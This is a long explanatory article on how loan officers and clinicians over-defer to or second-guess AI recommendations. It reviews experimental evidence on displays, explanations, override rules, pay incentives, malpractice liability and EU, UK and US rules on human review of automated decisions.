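Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. Overall accuracy is the same for every case, so it can't help anyone decide which answers to reject. Showing it raised participants' odds of following the AI by about 30% but didn't make them better at spotting its mistakes.

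Behzad and colleagues calculated accuracy on similar people by training a second, simpler model to predict when the first would be wrong. This model sorted people into groups by characteristics such as age and occupation, and the screen showed how often the AI had been right about people in the same group. A hospital could do the same with patients. If its X-ray model often mistook old scars for disease, radiologists would see a low accuracy figure for patients with scars, provided the hospital recorded scars in its data.

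These figures can also mislead. Behzad and colleagues chose the cases so that the AI's confidence and its accuracy on similar people were low for half of its mistakes and high for the other half. When the figures were low, seeing the AI's confidence cut the odds of following a mistake by 39% compared with seeing only the answer, and seeing its accuracy on similar people cut them by 45%. When the figures were high, seeing its confidence multiplied those odds by 2.8, and seeing its accuracy on similar people multiplied them by 1.9.

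In a study by Gurney and colleagues, people who saw either the AI's confidence or its accuracy on similar cases followed its confident mistakes more often than people who saw neither. Showing accuracy on similar cases did less harm in these cases than showing confidence, but the difference was not statistically significant. These results don't support the paper's description of accuracy on similar cases as "especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident".

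### Giving reasons

Designers often hope that an explanation will let people check the model's reasoning and reject it when it is wrong. Xu and colleagues tested this in their dermatology study. The figures here come from the 2025 preprint, but the study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

In one experiment, 623 members of the public decided whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 images with and without the AI, which was right about ten of them. With the AI, everyone saw its answer. Some also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced it, some saw similar images with the same diagnosis, and some read an explanation by a language model. The table shows how much their accuracy changed.

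| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Explanations that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. The written explanation still raised average accuracy the most, by 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the answer alone, because the AI was right five times out of six. If these effects stayed the same with a weaker AI, the written explanation would do better on average than the answer alone as long as the AI was right at least 58% of the time. An organization that looked only at average accuracy would therefore choose the written explanation, even though it increased over-deference the most.

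After the AI made its prediction, the language model wrote an explanation to support it. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma. The explanation pointed out that one half of the mole did not match the other, which is a recognized sign of melanoma. A lay person can see that the mole is uneven, but may not know that harmless moles can be uneven too.

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming up to three possible diagnoses for each skin condition. Without AI, their first choice was right 11.5% of the time, and AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Zewe reports that physicians did best when they saw only the AI's prediction, gained least from written explanations, and resisted wrong advice.

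That resistance offers limited reassurance, because someone who is right 11.5% of the time has very little accuracy to lose by following bad advice. Physicians could also add the AI's suggestion to their list without removing their own diagnoses. They might defer more on conditions they usually diagnose correctly, where a wrong suggestion could replace a right answer. Xu and colleagues caution that their two experiments are not directly comparable because the tasks were so different.

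Other studies of clinicians disagree about whether explanations help. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that heat maps of the chest X-rays in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment did not help clinicians catch the AI's bad advice. But in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists were more accurate with explanations than with the AI's predictions alone, and the gain was unrelated to their experience.

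One possible reason is that a heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the AI's output but not what the AI inferred from them. A specialist who reads "irregular border" can check whether the border is irregular and judge how much that matters. If this is right, explanations should help most when they contain a claim that the reviewer knows enough to dispute.

In field experiments by Wang, Zhang and Lu and by Lu and Zhang, people reviewing loans were better at choosing when to disagree with an algorithm if they could see its reasons. The effect was strongest when the reasons contradicted the score, a mismatch known as algorithm self-contradiction. Suppose a model rates an applicant as high risk but lists a long record of repaid loans and a stable income as the main factors. The mismatch gives the loan officer a reason to look more closely at this application, even before they know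 whether the score or the reasons are wrong.

A written explanation of the kind Xu and colleagues tested would remove that clue, because a language model that has to justify a high-risk score will select facts that support it. A lender that wants its officers to notice contradictions should show them the factors that produced the score, including those that count against it.

Reasons for a score can also show an officer when contextual information matters. If the bakery's score is poor mainly because sales fell last summer, an officer who knows about the roadworks has grounds to discount the score. If it is poor mainly because the owner has missed payments in the past, the roadworks matter much less. An officer who saw only the score of 24% could not tell which was the case.

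### Making people stop and think

Cognitive forcing means adding a step that interrupts quick acceptance of advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three designs in which people had to decide before seeing the AI's advice, wait for it to appear, or click to request it. These steps reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

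An earlier trial by Qazi and colleagues showed that physicians with AI training still followed errors planted in AI advice. In 2026, the group tested behavioural nudges with 72 physicians. Evaluations of such nudges need to include cases where the advice is right as well as cases where it is wrong, because right advice is usually far more common.

Suppose a model is right in 90 of 100 cases. A doctor accepts eight of its ten wrong answers and rejects five of its 90 correct ones, making 13 errors. The hospital then starts warning the doctor in every case to consider whether the model is wrong. The doctor now accepts four of the wrong answers but rejects ten of the correct ones, making 14 errors. The warning halves over-deference but makes the doctor slightly less accurate. It may still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a correct one.

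A warning that appears only when the model is unreliable should cause less second-guessing. Suppose the model makes ten mistakes in 100 cases, and six of them are among 20 cases where it has done badly on similar patients. A warning on only those 20 cases would leave the other 80 undisturbed, but it would do nothing about the four mistakes among them.

The extra time depends on the step. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians took an average of 688 seconds per case when they answered first and 631 when they saw the chatbot's analysis first. The 57-second difference was not statistically significant, but it rose to 92 seconds and became significant when the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions. For a doctor who sees 30 patients a day, an extra 57 seconds per patient would add nearly half an hour. Routine cases would probably take less extra time than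 the difficult written cases in the trial.

Zewe describes another way to use the extra step, in which the doctor gives a diagnosis first and the AI then suggests other conditions to consider. This might help the doctor notice something they missed, without giving them a single answer to accept or reject. No one has yet tested whether it works better than an ordinary second opinion.

### Which choice counters which failure

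The table matches each choice to the failure it is most likely to reduce.

| Choice | Failure it may reduce | What it may make worse |
|---|---|---|
| Person answers first | Over-deference | Second-guessing, if people defend their first answer |
| AI's answer first | Second-guessing | Over-deference |
| Second doctor settles disagreements | Both, if doctors are accurate enough | Workload |
| Yes-or-no signal instead of exact score | Second-guessing | Use of contextual information |
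| Confidence or accuracy on similar cases | Both, when the figure is a good guide | Over-deference to confident mistakes |
| Written explanation supporting the answer | Second-guessing, at least among lay people | Over-deference |
| The factors behind the score | Both, if the reviewer can dispute them | Reading time |
| Warning on every case | Over-deference | Second-guessing |

An institution should therefore find out whether its reviewers do more harm by relying too much on the model or by overriding it too often before it changes what they see. The radiologist who dismissed a suspicious opacity because of a low score relied too much on the model. Recording an even chance of serious disease before seeing the score might have prevented this. A yes-or-no signal would have made things worse by replacing the score with "no follow-up needed". The same signal might help a loan officer who keeps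 refusing good applicants on a hunch, while a warning to question the model would encourage the habit.

Staff who use the same screen may also need different remedies. The radiologists Goldsmith-Pinkham studied differed widely in how often they rejected the software's flags, so a general warning would help some and harm others. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that 45% of their loan specialists would do better with a cutoff other than 50%, and that giving each person their best cutoff would raise accuracy by another 2.5 points. They predicted that gain from ten decisions per person under each condition and are now testing it in a new experiment.

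## Setting override rules, incentives and responsibility

A well-designed interface can help a loan officer or a radiologist see that the model is wrong, but they also need permission to override it. Their employer has to decide who may override the model, what counts as a good reason, and what happens to someone whose override turns out badly. Pay and fear of blame also matter, because either can lead people to ignore what they know.

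### Approving below the cutoff and refusing above it

Lenders usually sort overrides by direction. The terms come from credit scores, where a higher number means a safer borrower. A low-side override approves someone who scored below the cutoff, and a high-side override refuses someone who scored above it. The invented bank scores the risk of default instead, so a higher number means a riskier borrower, but approving the bakery was still a low-side override.

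The bank should track high-side overrides, where an officer refuses an applicant the model would approve, separately from low-side overrides, where an officer approves one the model would refuse, because it never learns whether the people refused would have repaid. If approving applicants with a 10% risk of default earns the bank $3,000 each on average, every refusal costs it that much unless the officer knows something the model doesn't. But a refused applicant can't default, so an officer who wants to stay out of trouble has good reason to refuse too many people. The bank can counter this by having a second officer decide a random sample of these applications without knowing the first officer's decision.

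Neither term applies unless the model has made a recommendation. Under the three-way rule worked out earlier, the model makes no recommendation for applicants with a risk between 6% and 34%. The bank refers them all to an officer, whose decision is therefore not an override. If the bank kept counting every departure from its old 20% cutoff, it would record officers' ordinary decisions as exceptions.

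### Reasons that someone can check

A reason code is a label that a loan officer picks from a short list when overriding the model. Suppose officers approve 200 applicants whom the model would have declined, each with a predicted default risk of 26%. The table groups these loans by reason code.

| Reason | Loans | Defaults | Default rate | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New contract or other documented income | 80 | 10 | 12.5% | +$180,000 |
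| Temporary disruption, now over | 60 | 11 | 18% | +$30,000 |
| Good character or long acquaintance | 60 | 19 | 32% | −$210,000 |
| All overrides | 200 | 40 | 20% | $0 |

The officers chose better than the score alone would have, since 20% of these borrowers defaulted rather than 26%, but the bank only broke even. Without the officers' reasons, the bank might conclude that overrides are a waste of time, but the reasons let it keep the first kind and stop the third. It should wait for more data on the second, because 11 defaults where the model predicted about 16 could easily be luck.

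Many lenders also set a tolerance limit, which caps the share of applications that officers may override. The limit reduces the damage if officers judge badly, but it restricts good overrides as well as bad ones. In this example, halving all three kinds of override would have gained the bank nothing, while ending only the third kind would have gained it $210,000. Lenders therefore do better to review overrides when the limit is reached than to ban further ones.

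Lenders may also require a second sign-off. *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014; a different Agarwal from the one behind the radiology experiment) describes this practice at one of the largest US commercial banks. Officers who lent to small businesses could adjust an applicant's internal score, but had to justify any departure from the bank's usual practice. The officer and the branch manager then decided together, and risk-management staff watched local overrides closely. Most branches had only one loan officer, so the officer who proposed a loan was usually also one of the two people who approved it.

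Hospitals tend to require less justification for an override. A doctor who dismisses an alert typically picks a reason from a list or types one into a box, without needing anyone else's approval. Free text is often useless for learning from overrides. The box accepts entries such as "aware", "ok" or a full stop, and a doctor with patients waiting has every reason to type whatever closes the window fastest. Even an honest "will monitor" leaves out information the doctor had and the software lacked. Someone also has to read thousands of these entries before the hospital can count the reasons for overrides.

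Doctors who must choose an override reason from a list may pick the first one because it is quickest. A list works better when each reason on it can be checked. For example, the next blood test will confirm or contradict "Kidney function has recovered since this result", but "Benefit outweighs risk" can't be checked. Doctors already override most alerts, and asking for a reason every time would add to their burden, so a hospital might require one only for the most serious alerts and review a sample of the rest.

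A short rule for the invented bank and hospital might read as follows.

1. The loan officer who reviewed an application may override the model in either direction. On loans above $100,000, a second person must agree, and that person's pay must not depend on how much the bank lends. A radiologist may override the software alone, since waiting for a second signature could delay a patient's care.
2. The grounds must be a specific fact about this case that the model lacked or got wrong. Distrust of the model, a good feeling about the applicant and the memory of one bad loan do not qualify.
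3. Before anyone knows the outcome, the person records the model's output, their own estimate, a reason from the list, and where a colleague could verify the fact.
4. The institution reviews the two directions separately, reason by reason, and withdraws a reason that does harm over a fair number of cases.
5. Nobody faces discipline because one properly recorded override turned out badly. Agreeing with the model is no defence for ignoring a fact in plain view.

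The second clause leads to different outcomes in the two German loan cases described earlier. The applicant whose severance pay would last until his pension began could have his loan, because the software had wrongly treated him as having no income. The colleague could not block the other loan just because they remembered a single default in the same industry.

### What happened when a bank paid for volume

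Override rules apply when a loan officer departs from the model's recommendation. They have much less effect when an officer learns something bad about an applicant with a good score and says nothing, because the record then shows only that the officer agreed with the model.

The bank that Agarwal and Ben-David studied ran into this problem in 2005. It wanted its officers to find new customers, so it changed the pay of about half of its small-business loan officers in New England. It cut their fixed salary by 20% and offered a bonus based on the dollars they lent (half the weight), the number of loans they made (a quarter) and how fast they decided (a quarter). Officers lost the bonus if a later review found unsatisfactory underwriting in more than 5% of their approvals. The other officers kept their old salaries. The data cover more than 30,000 applications and more than 130 officers over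 two years spanning the change.

Officers on the new scheme made 31% more loans, their loans were 15% larger, and the default rate rose by 24%. Agarwal and Ben-David found that applications had not increased in number or improved in quality, so the officers had approved more of the people who were applying anyway.

The borrowers' credit quality on paper had not fallen, and neither the officers' own risk ratings nor the interest rates had changed. Agarwal and Ben-David conclude that the officers were overlooking unfavourable soft information when the hard information looked good. They reached this conclusion by elimination, because the data don't include soft information. The scheme also rewarded speed, so officers in a hurry may never have learned the unfavourable information. The experiment can't distinguish officers who stopped asking for it from those who knew it and ignored it.

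The bank grouped the officers by which of two personnel computer systems, left over from a merger, held their records, rather than at random. The two groups' applications and loans had looked similar in the year before the change, so the officers' backgrounds are unlikely to explain the result. Agarwal and Ben-David cite an experiment by Cole, Kanz and Klapper that had similar results. Loan officers at an Indian bank approved more applications when they earned money for volume, and the quality of the loans fell.

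A higher default rate doesn't prove that the scheme lost money. If officers made 131 loans where they used to make 100, and the default rate rose by 24%, the number of defaults rose by about 62%. If all the extra defaults came from the 31 extra loans, those loans defaulted at twice the old rate. The true figure is lower, because the larger loans to other borrowers also contributed. The invented bank breaks even at a 20% default rate, so if its old rate were 5%, extra loans that defaulted at 10% would still be profitable.

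The damage to the bank's model is harder to excuse. Outside credit scores predicted defaults well on loans made by officers on fixed salaries, but lost their predictive power on those made by officers on the bonus scheme. A more elaborate model that Agarwal and Ben-David fitted also failed under the bonus scheme, but only for unusually large loans, which had few precedents in the data. A bank that changes how it pays its staff may therefore need to test its model again, even if the software hasn't changed.

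The bank already had nearly every control described above. Officers had to justify deviations, a manager shared each decision, risk staff monitored overrides, and a quality review could cancel the bonus. Branch managers' pay depended on the success of their credit decisions, not on volume. Defaults still rose, probably because the managers, risk staff and reviewers all relied on the officer to describe the applicant.

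The obvious correction to paying staff only for the quantity of loans they make is to pay them for loan quality as well. A lender in Zhejiang that tried this got mixed results, and quality is slow to measure because loans take months or years to go bad.

### Paying people to think for themselves

Effort is a problem even where nobody earns a commission. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that a person who knows exactly how accurate the AI is may still follow it too often. Suppose someone gains a reward for a correct decision, pays a penalty for a wrong one, and finds it a burden to work through a case alone. They will accept the AI's answer whenever:

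chance the AI is right ≥ chance the person is right − effort / (reward + penalty)

If the reward and the penalty are $10 each and the effort feels like a cost of $3, the last term is 0.15. A person who would be right 80% of the time working alone will then accept advice from any AI that is right at least 65% of the time. A bonus for correct independent answers can cancel this effect if it equals the cost of the effort divided by the person's chance of being right, or $3 / 0.8 = $3.75.

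Holstein and colleagues tested the idea on 180 Americans recruited online, in three groups of 60. Participants had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then chose to accept the answer or work alone. One group earned six pence for every correct answer. The second earned three pence, plus three more if they had chosen to work alone. The third also earned three pence, plus six more for working alone on images where the AI was unsure.

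| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus where AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Chose to work alone, then gave the AI's answer | 17% | 45% | 32% |
| Correct overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Correct where people tend to beat the AI | 50% | 48% | 57% |
| Correct where the AI tends to beat people | 81% | 84% | 87% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

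Both bonuses sharply reduced how often people accepted the AI's answer, including on images where they should have accepted it. Many participants collected the bonus by opting to work alone and then entering the AI's answer, which they had just seen, and some said so. Not all matching answers were copies, since a participant and the AI would also match when both were right. But the group offered a bonus on every image also finished the most images, which is hard to explain if its members were thinking harder.

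Holstein and colleagues conclude that the targeted bonus improves decisions and the universal one harms them. The evidence is weaker than their significance tests suggest. The overall differences in accuracy are one percentage point in each direction, about a tenth of a standard deviation. With 60 people in a group, an ordinary test would not distinguish differences this small from chance. The targeted bonus also slowed people down. Multiplying accuracy by images completed gives about 15 correct answers per person in that group, compared with 16 for people with no bonus.

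The fall in reliance is much too large to be chance, so the experiment shows that pay changes how often people defer. It also shows that hospitals should avoid rewarding independent judgment after displaying the AI's answer, because this encourages people to copy it. Hiding the answer until doctors have recorded their own would prevent this. Holstein and colleagues point out that medicine keeps the records such a bonus would need, but that fixed salaries make bonuses harder to introduce.

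### How jurors treat a doctor who disagreed

For most doctors, the penalty in that formula is a lawsuit rather than a lost bonus. Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, and his colleagues have used mock juries to study how AI changes that risk, because there are few real precedents and most malpractice cases settle out of court.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the researchers' first experiment, published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. More than 1,300 members of the public read about two radiologists being sued, one for missing a brain bleed and the other for missing an abnormality in a patient's chest. The researchers varied what they told participants about AI. The table shows the results for the brain bleed case.

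| What jurors learned | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 56% |
| AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| AI missed it too, and how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 73% |

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) gives the exact figure in the last row as 72.9%, and reports 78.7% for the chest case, in which the AI had found a lung cancer. Fewer jurors blamed the radiologist when they learned the AI's error rate.

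Bernstein suggests that people think of AI as magic and feel more sympathy for a doctor who contradicts it once they know it makes mistakes. This makes sense when the AI had raised a flag, because a juror who knows that many flags are false can see why a careful radiologist might dismiss one. It explains the third row less well. If the AI is fallible, its agreement with the radiologist should be a weaker defence, yet jurors became more lenient. Perhaps they reasoned that if software that seldom misses a bleed had missed this one, it must have been very hard to see.

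A second experiment used the same brain bleed, which the AI had correctly flagged, and 282 new participants. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the flag. In the other, the radiologist read it without the AI and then with it, and found no bleed either time. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 74.7% of jurors sided with the patient after the single reading and 52.9% after the double one. The second figure is close to the first experiment's result without AI, so reading twice seems to remove most of the extra blame for disagreeing with the AI.

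Reading first without the AI also helps protect against over-deference, as discussed in the previous section. But the experiment changed both the number of readings and whether the radiologist had formed an opinion before seeing the flag together, so it can't show which change impressed the jurors. If it was the early opinion, a single reading recorded before the flag appears might do nearly as well and take less time. AJMC (2026), a managed-care news site, adds that nobody knows whether double reading helps a radiologist when the AI has also missed the abnormality.

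Jurors don't simply expect doctors to follow AI advice. For *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues asked 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians to judge a fictional doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, while American juries decide between the experts on each side. An AI recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or an unusual one, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The patient came to harm in every case. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision.

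| Dose given | AI's advice | US adults | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Same dose | 5.5 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Standard | The unusual dose | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| Unusual | Same dose | 5.2 | 6.1 | 4.8 |
| Unusual | The standard dose | 4.7 | 5.3 | 4.7 |

Tacconelli and colleagues found that participants in all three groups judged a doctor less reasonable for rejecting advice to give the standard dose than for accepting it. When the advice was unusual, accepting or rejecting it made little difference. The American results match an earlier experiment with 2,000 adults by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*. These results give little support to legal scholars' prediction that malpractice law would frighten doctors away from unusual AI advice.

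When doctors gave the same dose, American adults rated them about 0.4 points higher if the AI had recommended it, whether or not the dose was standard. German physicians showed a clear preference of this kind only for the unusual dose, and German adults only for the standard one. The effects are modest, and even the lowest average rating is above the middle of the scale. But the effects still give a doctor who wants to be safe in court a reason to agree with the software.

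### From blame to extra tests

The invented hospital treats a missed tumour as nine times as bad as an unnecessary scan, so a scan is justified above a 10% risk. Suppose the fear of a lawsuit makes a miss feel twice as bad to the radiologist when the software has flagged the image. The radiologist will then order a scan whenever the risk exceeds about 5%. The extra patients scanned each have less than a 10% chance of a tumour, so more than nine in ten of them will go through the anxiety, the radiation and perhaps the bill without having one. Bernstein told Bettelheim that he worries about this kind of defensive medicine. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, his co-author Grayson Baird describes radiologists who avoid disagreeing with AI because "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high".

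Jurors were, if anything, slightly more forgiving of a radiologist who missed a bleed when the AI had missed it too, so radiologists may have less reason to fear missing something on an image without a flag. Fear of lawsuits could therefore encourage both forms of over-deference: acting on false flags and missing abnormalities that the AI did not flag.

These predictions come from mock jurors who read short descriptions and heard no lawyers or expert witnesses. None of the experiments measured whether fear of lawsuits leads radiologists to order more scans. But *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey in which more than 52% of breast imaging specialists named lawsuits as a source of stress. It also notes that some hospitals permanently keep the AI's findings on the stored images, where a patient's lawyer could presumably find them.

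### Who should answer for the mistake

In November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, called for federal and state laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product they used as intended harms a patient. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, reports that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Where a hospital, insurer or vendor requires doctors to use a particular product, the AMA wants that organization to be responsible for the resulting errors. According to Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, the AMA's framework also objects to indemnification clauses, contract terms that pass a vendor's legal costs on to someone else.

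The AMA's best argument concerns errors that doctors cannot catch. An AI may base a sensible-looking recommendation on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the doctor may be unable to check the inputs. A triage system may misjudge how ill a patient is before any doctor is involved. Contracts can still leave the doctor responsible. In an Alabama case over a patient's death, the developer of a heart screening tool escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Johns Hopkins University researchers quoted by Bettelheim found that people consistently hold doctors more liable than vendors, health systems or regulators, because doctors seem to be in control.

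The case for leaving responsibility with the clinician also rests on control. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* reports that most legal experts treat an AI that only makes suggestions as a tool, like a diagnostic test, which a doctor has a duty to use properly. The clinician is often the last person who can stop a mistake and the only one who has examined the patient. Removing the penalty for a wrong decision also removes a reason to check. In Holstein and colleagues' formula, cutting the penalty from $10 to zero doubles the last term to 0.30, so the person who would be right 80% of the time accepts an AI that is right only half the time. Moving all the liability to vendors could also backfire, because a company that pays for every missed cancer will want its software to flag almost everything.

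Radiologists are split on who should bear legal responsibility for an AI system's errors. In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to bear it, and another 41% preferred to share it with the manufacturer.

The effect of the AMA's proposed laws would depend largely on what counts as using a product "as intended". If that means checking the output against the patient, doctors who accept bad advice without checking would remain liable, so they would still have a reason to check. If it means only using the software for an approved purpose, the protection from liability would reward doctors for deferring to it. The mock-jury results also suggest a narrower aim than immunity, which is to make a careful doctor's legal risk the same whether or not they agreed with the AI. Hospitals can work towards that now by recording the doctor's first reading and the software's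 error rates, so that a jury can see both.

Responsibility could also fall on whoever was able to prevent the error. The vendor would answer for a hidden flaw in the model, and the hospital for requiring a tool it had never tested on its own patients. In the hypothetical X-ray case, the software worked as promised. The radiologist disregarded information that the model did not have, and so bears much of the blame. The hospital bears the rest if its worklist left no time for a second look.

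## Meeting legal duties and official guidance on human review

The law limits how banks and hospitals can divide decisions between models and people. In lending, it mostly gives rights to applicants, such as the right to have a person reconsider a refusal. In medicine, much of it governs the software, and US law exempts some programs from medical device regulation if a clinician can check their advice. Both approaches depend on the reviewer catching the model's mistakes, which people often failed to do in the experiments described earlier.

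### When a credit score counts as the decision

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects. The law's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender may still automate such decisions if a contract with the customer makes this necessary, a law authorizes it, or the customer explicitly agrees. When the basis is a contract or consent, the customer can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. The article protects people, not companies, so it would cover a baker who borrows as a sole trader but not a bakery that borrows as a limited company.

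The word "solely" seems to let lenders avoid the article's requirements simply by having an employee sign every refusal. Züger and colleagues report that the article has led companies to add people to automated processes as a formality.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case involved SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that the bank had made the decision. In this case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. If the court had counted only the bank's step, the applicant would have had to seek an explanation from a bank that did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

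Züger and colleagues read the ruling more broadly, as covering any process in which a person merely accepts the system's recommendation. This extension is reasonable, but the case concerned a score from an outside company, and the court did not say how much reliance is too much. A bank whose officers interview applicants and can approve someone with a poor score is in a better position than one whose staff see only the score. The bank should not try to prove its independence by having officers override the model more often, because that could produce more bad decisions.

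The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package to simplify digital law. EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, objects that this would abandon the article's current prohibition, which has limited exceptions. In March, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), a draft by the member states' governments appeared to drop the change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that those governments agreed their position on the whole package on 21 October. *Ranking*, by the privacy group noyb, analyses more than 1,000 amendments proposed in the European Parliament to the package's privacy rules. Until the Council and Parliament agree on a text, the existing article remains the law.

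### Rights to a review and to reasons

The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive gives borrowers a clearer right. The directive applies from 20 November 2026, through national laws, to most consumer loans of up to €100,000. If a lender's assessment of a consumer involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can demand an explanation of the assessment, express a view, and have the lender review both the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses an application after automated processing must tell the consumer about this right. The right applies even if the processing was not the sole basis of the decision, so a lender cannot refuse a review because an officer was involved.

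In the UK, by contrast, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has let organizations automate significant decisions more freely since February 2026, unless the decisions use sensitive data, such as health records. Organizations must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them object, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act treats a decision as automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". The UK's data protection regulator gave some idea of what this means in AI guidance it wrote before the Act. It said reviewers should have the authority and competence to reject a recommendation, and should weigh it against other information rather than apply it routinely.

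US lending law requires lenders to explain refusals but does not require human review. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, lenders must give refused applicants specific reasons or tell them they can request those reasons. Telling someone they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The rule also covers business loans, so the invented bakery could find out why the bank had refused it.

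The official commentary on Regulation B covers handoffs between a score and an officer. If a lender refuses an application based on the score alone, the reasons it gives must come from the factors in the score. If the score falls in a "gray band" and an officer then refuses the application, the reasons must come from both the score and the officer's assessment. The officer therefore has to record specific reasons for the refusal, and could choose them from the list that the bank uses for overrides.

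Suppose the invented bank applies its three-way rule to personal loans, so that the model declines the riskiest applicants and an officer decides on those in the middle band.

| Place | Model declines the applicant alone | Officer declines after seeing the score |
|---|---|---|
| EU | The bank needs one of Article 22's exceptions, and the applicant can demand a review | The applicant can still demand a review. Article 22 may also apply if the officer relies heavily on the score |
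| UK | The bank may do this with ordinary data, but must offer human intervention | The rules on automated decisions do not apply if the officer's involvement is meaningful |
| US | The bank must give specific reasons drawn from the score | The bank must give specific reasons drawn from the score and the officer's assessment |

Explaining a decision and offering human review of it work best together. The German applicant had severance pay that would last until his pension began, but the software recorded that he had no income. He could correct this mistake only if someone told him about it. With only a right to review, he would have had to guess what to contest.

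### Whether a doctor can check the advice

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts software that advises clinicians if it meets four criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the exemption. Software makers must follow the law, but the guidance is not binding, and they can meet the criteria in other ways.

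1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart tracings.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a professional's judgment and does not replace or direct it.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

The X-ray model at the hypothetical hospital fails the first criterion, even if a radiologist can easily check its output. Many of the drug-interaction alerts discussed earlier can qualify if they meet the fourth.

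The FDA takes automation bias into account when interpreting the fourth criterion. It notes that this bias can cause errors of both commission and omission, and that the bias increases in urgent situations, when people have too little time to consider other information. The agency therefore does not regard software for time-critical decisions as open to independent review, however much explanation is provided.

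In its examples, the FDA says it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours, it remains a device that the FDA will oversee. The FDA would probably also oversee a sepsis alert that calls for rapid treatment. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, points out that the FDA still hasn't said when a decision becomes time-critical. The 2022 version of the guidance placed the same restriction under the third criterion, so moving it makes little practical difference.

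For less urgent decisions, the FDA recommends telling the clinician what the software is for, which data it needs, how its makers developed and tested it, and how well it worked on different groups of patients. The FDA also recommends that the output point out anything missing or unexpected in the patient's data. This is the most useful information for deciding whether to override a recommendation, because it concerns the specific patient. For example, if a recommendation depends on kidney function and the latest test result is missing, the doctor has a specific reason to doubt it.

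These recommendations affect the choice of display. Loan specialists made better decisions with a simple yes-or-no signal than with an exact score, but medical software that displayed only "treat" would make it harder for a doctor to review the basis for its advice. The FDA accepts a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the other criteria.

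The exemption's main weakness is that it depends on what the software is intended to let clinicians do. A program could provide all the information on the FDA's list, and users could still accept its advice without reading that information. Even reading it may not be enough. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, explanations did not stop clinicians from following a biased model. The FDA says that some developers may need to test whether users can review the basis for a recommendation, but it does not ask for a trial with planted errors, which would show whether users reject bad advice.

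### Guidance for hospitals

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, in its brief on AI and diagnosis, is more openly doubtful about human reviewers. Providers increasingly review AI output instead of producing their own diagnoses, which makes the clinician "the final filter". The agency warns that people are not always effective or consistent in this role. They may watch a reliable system less closely, fail to look beyond a plausible diagnosis, or examine an answer less carefully when it confirms what they already think.

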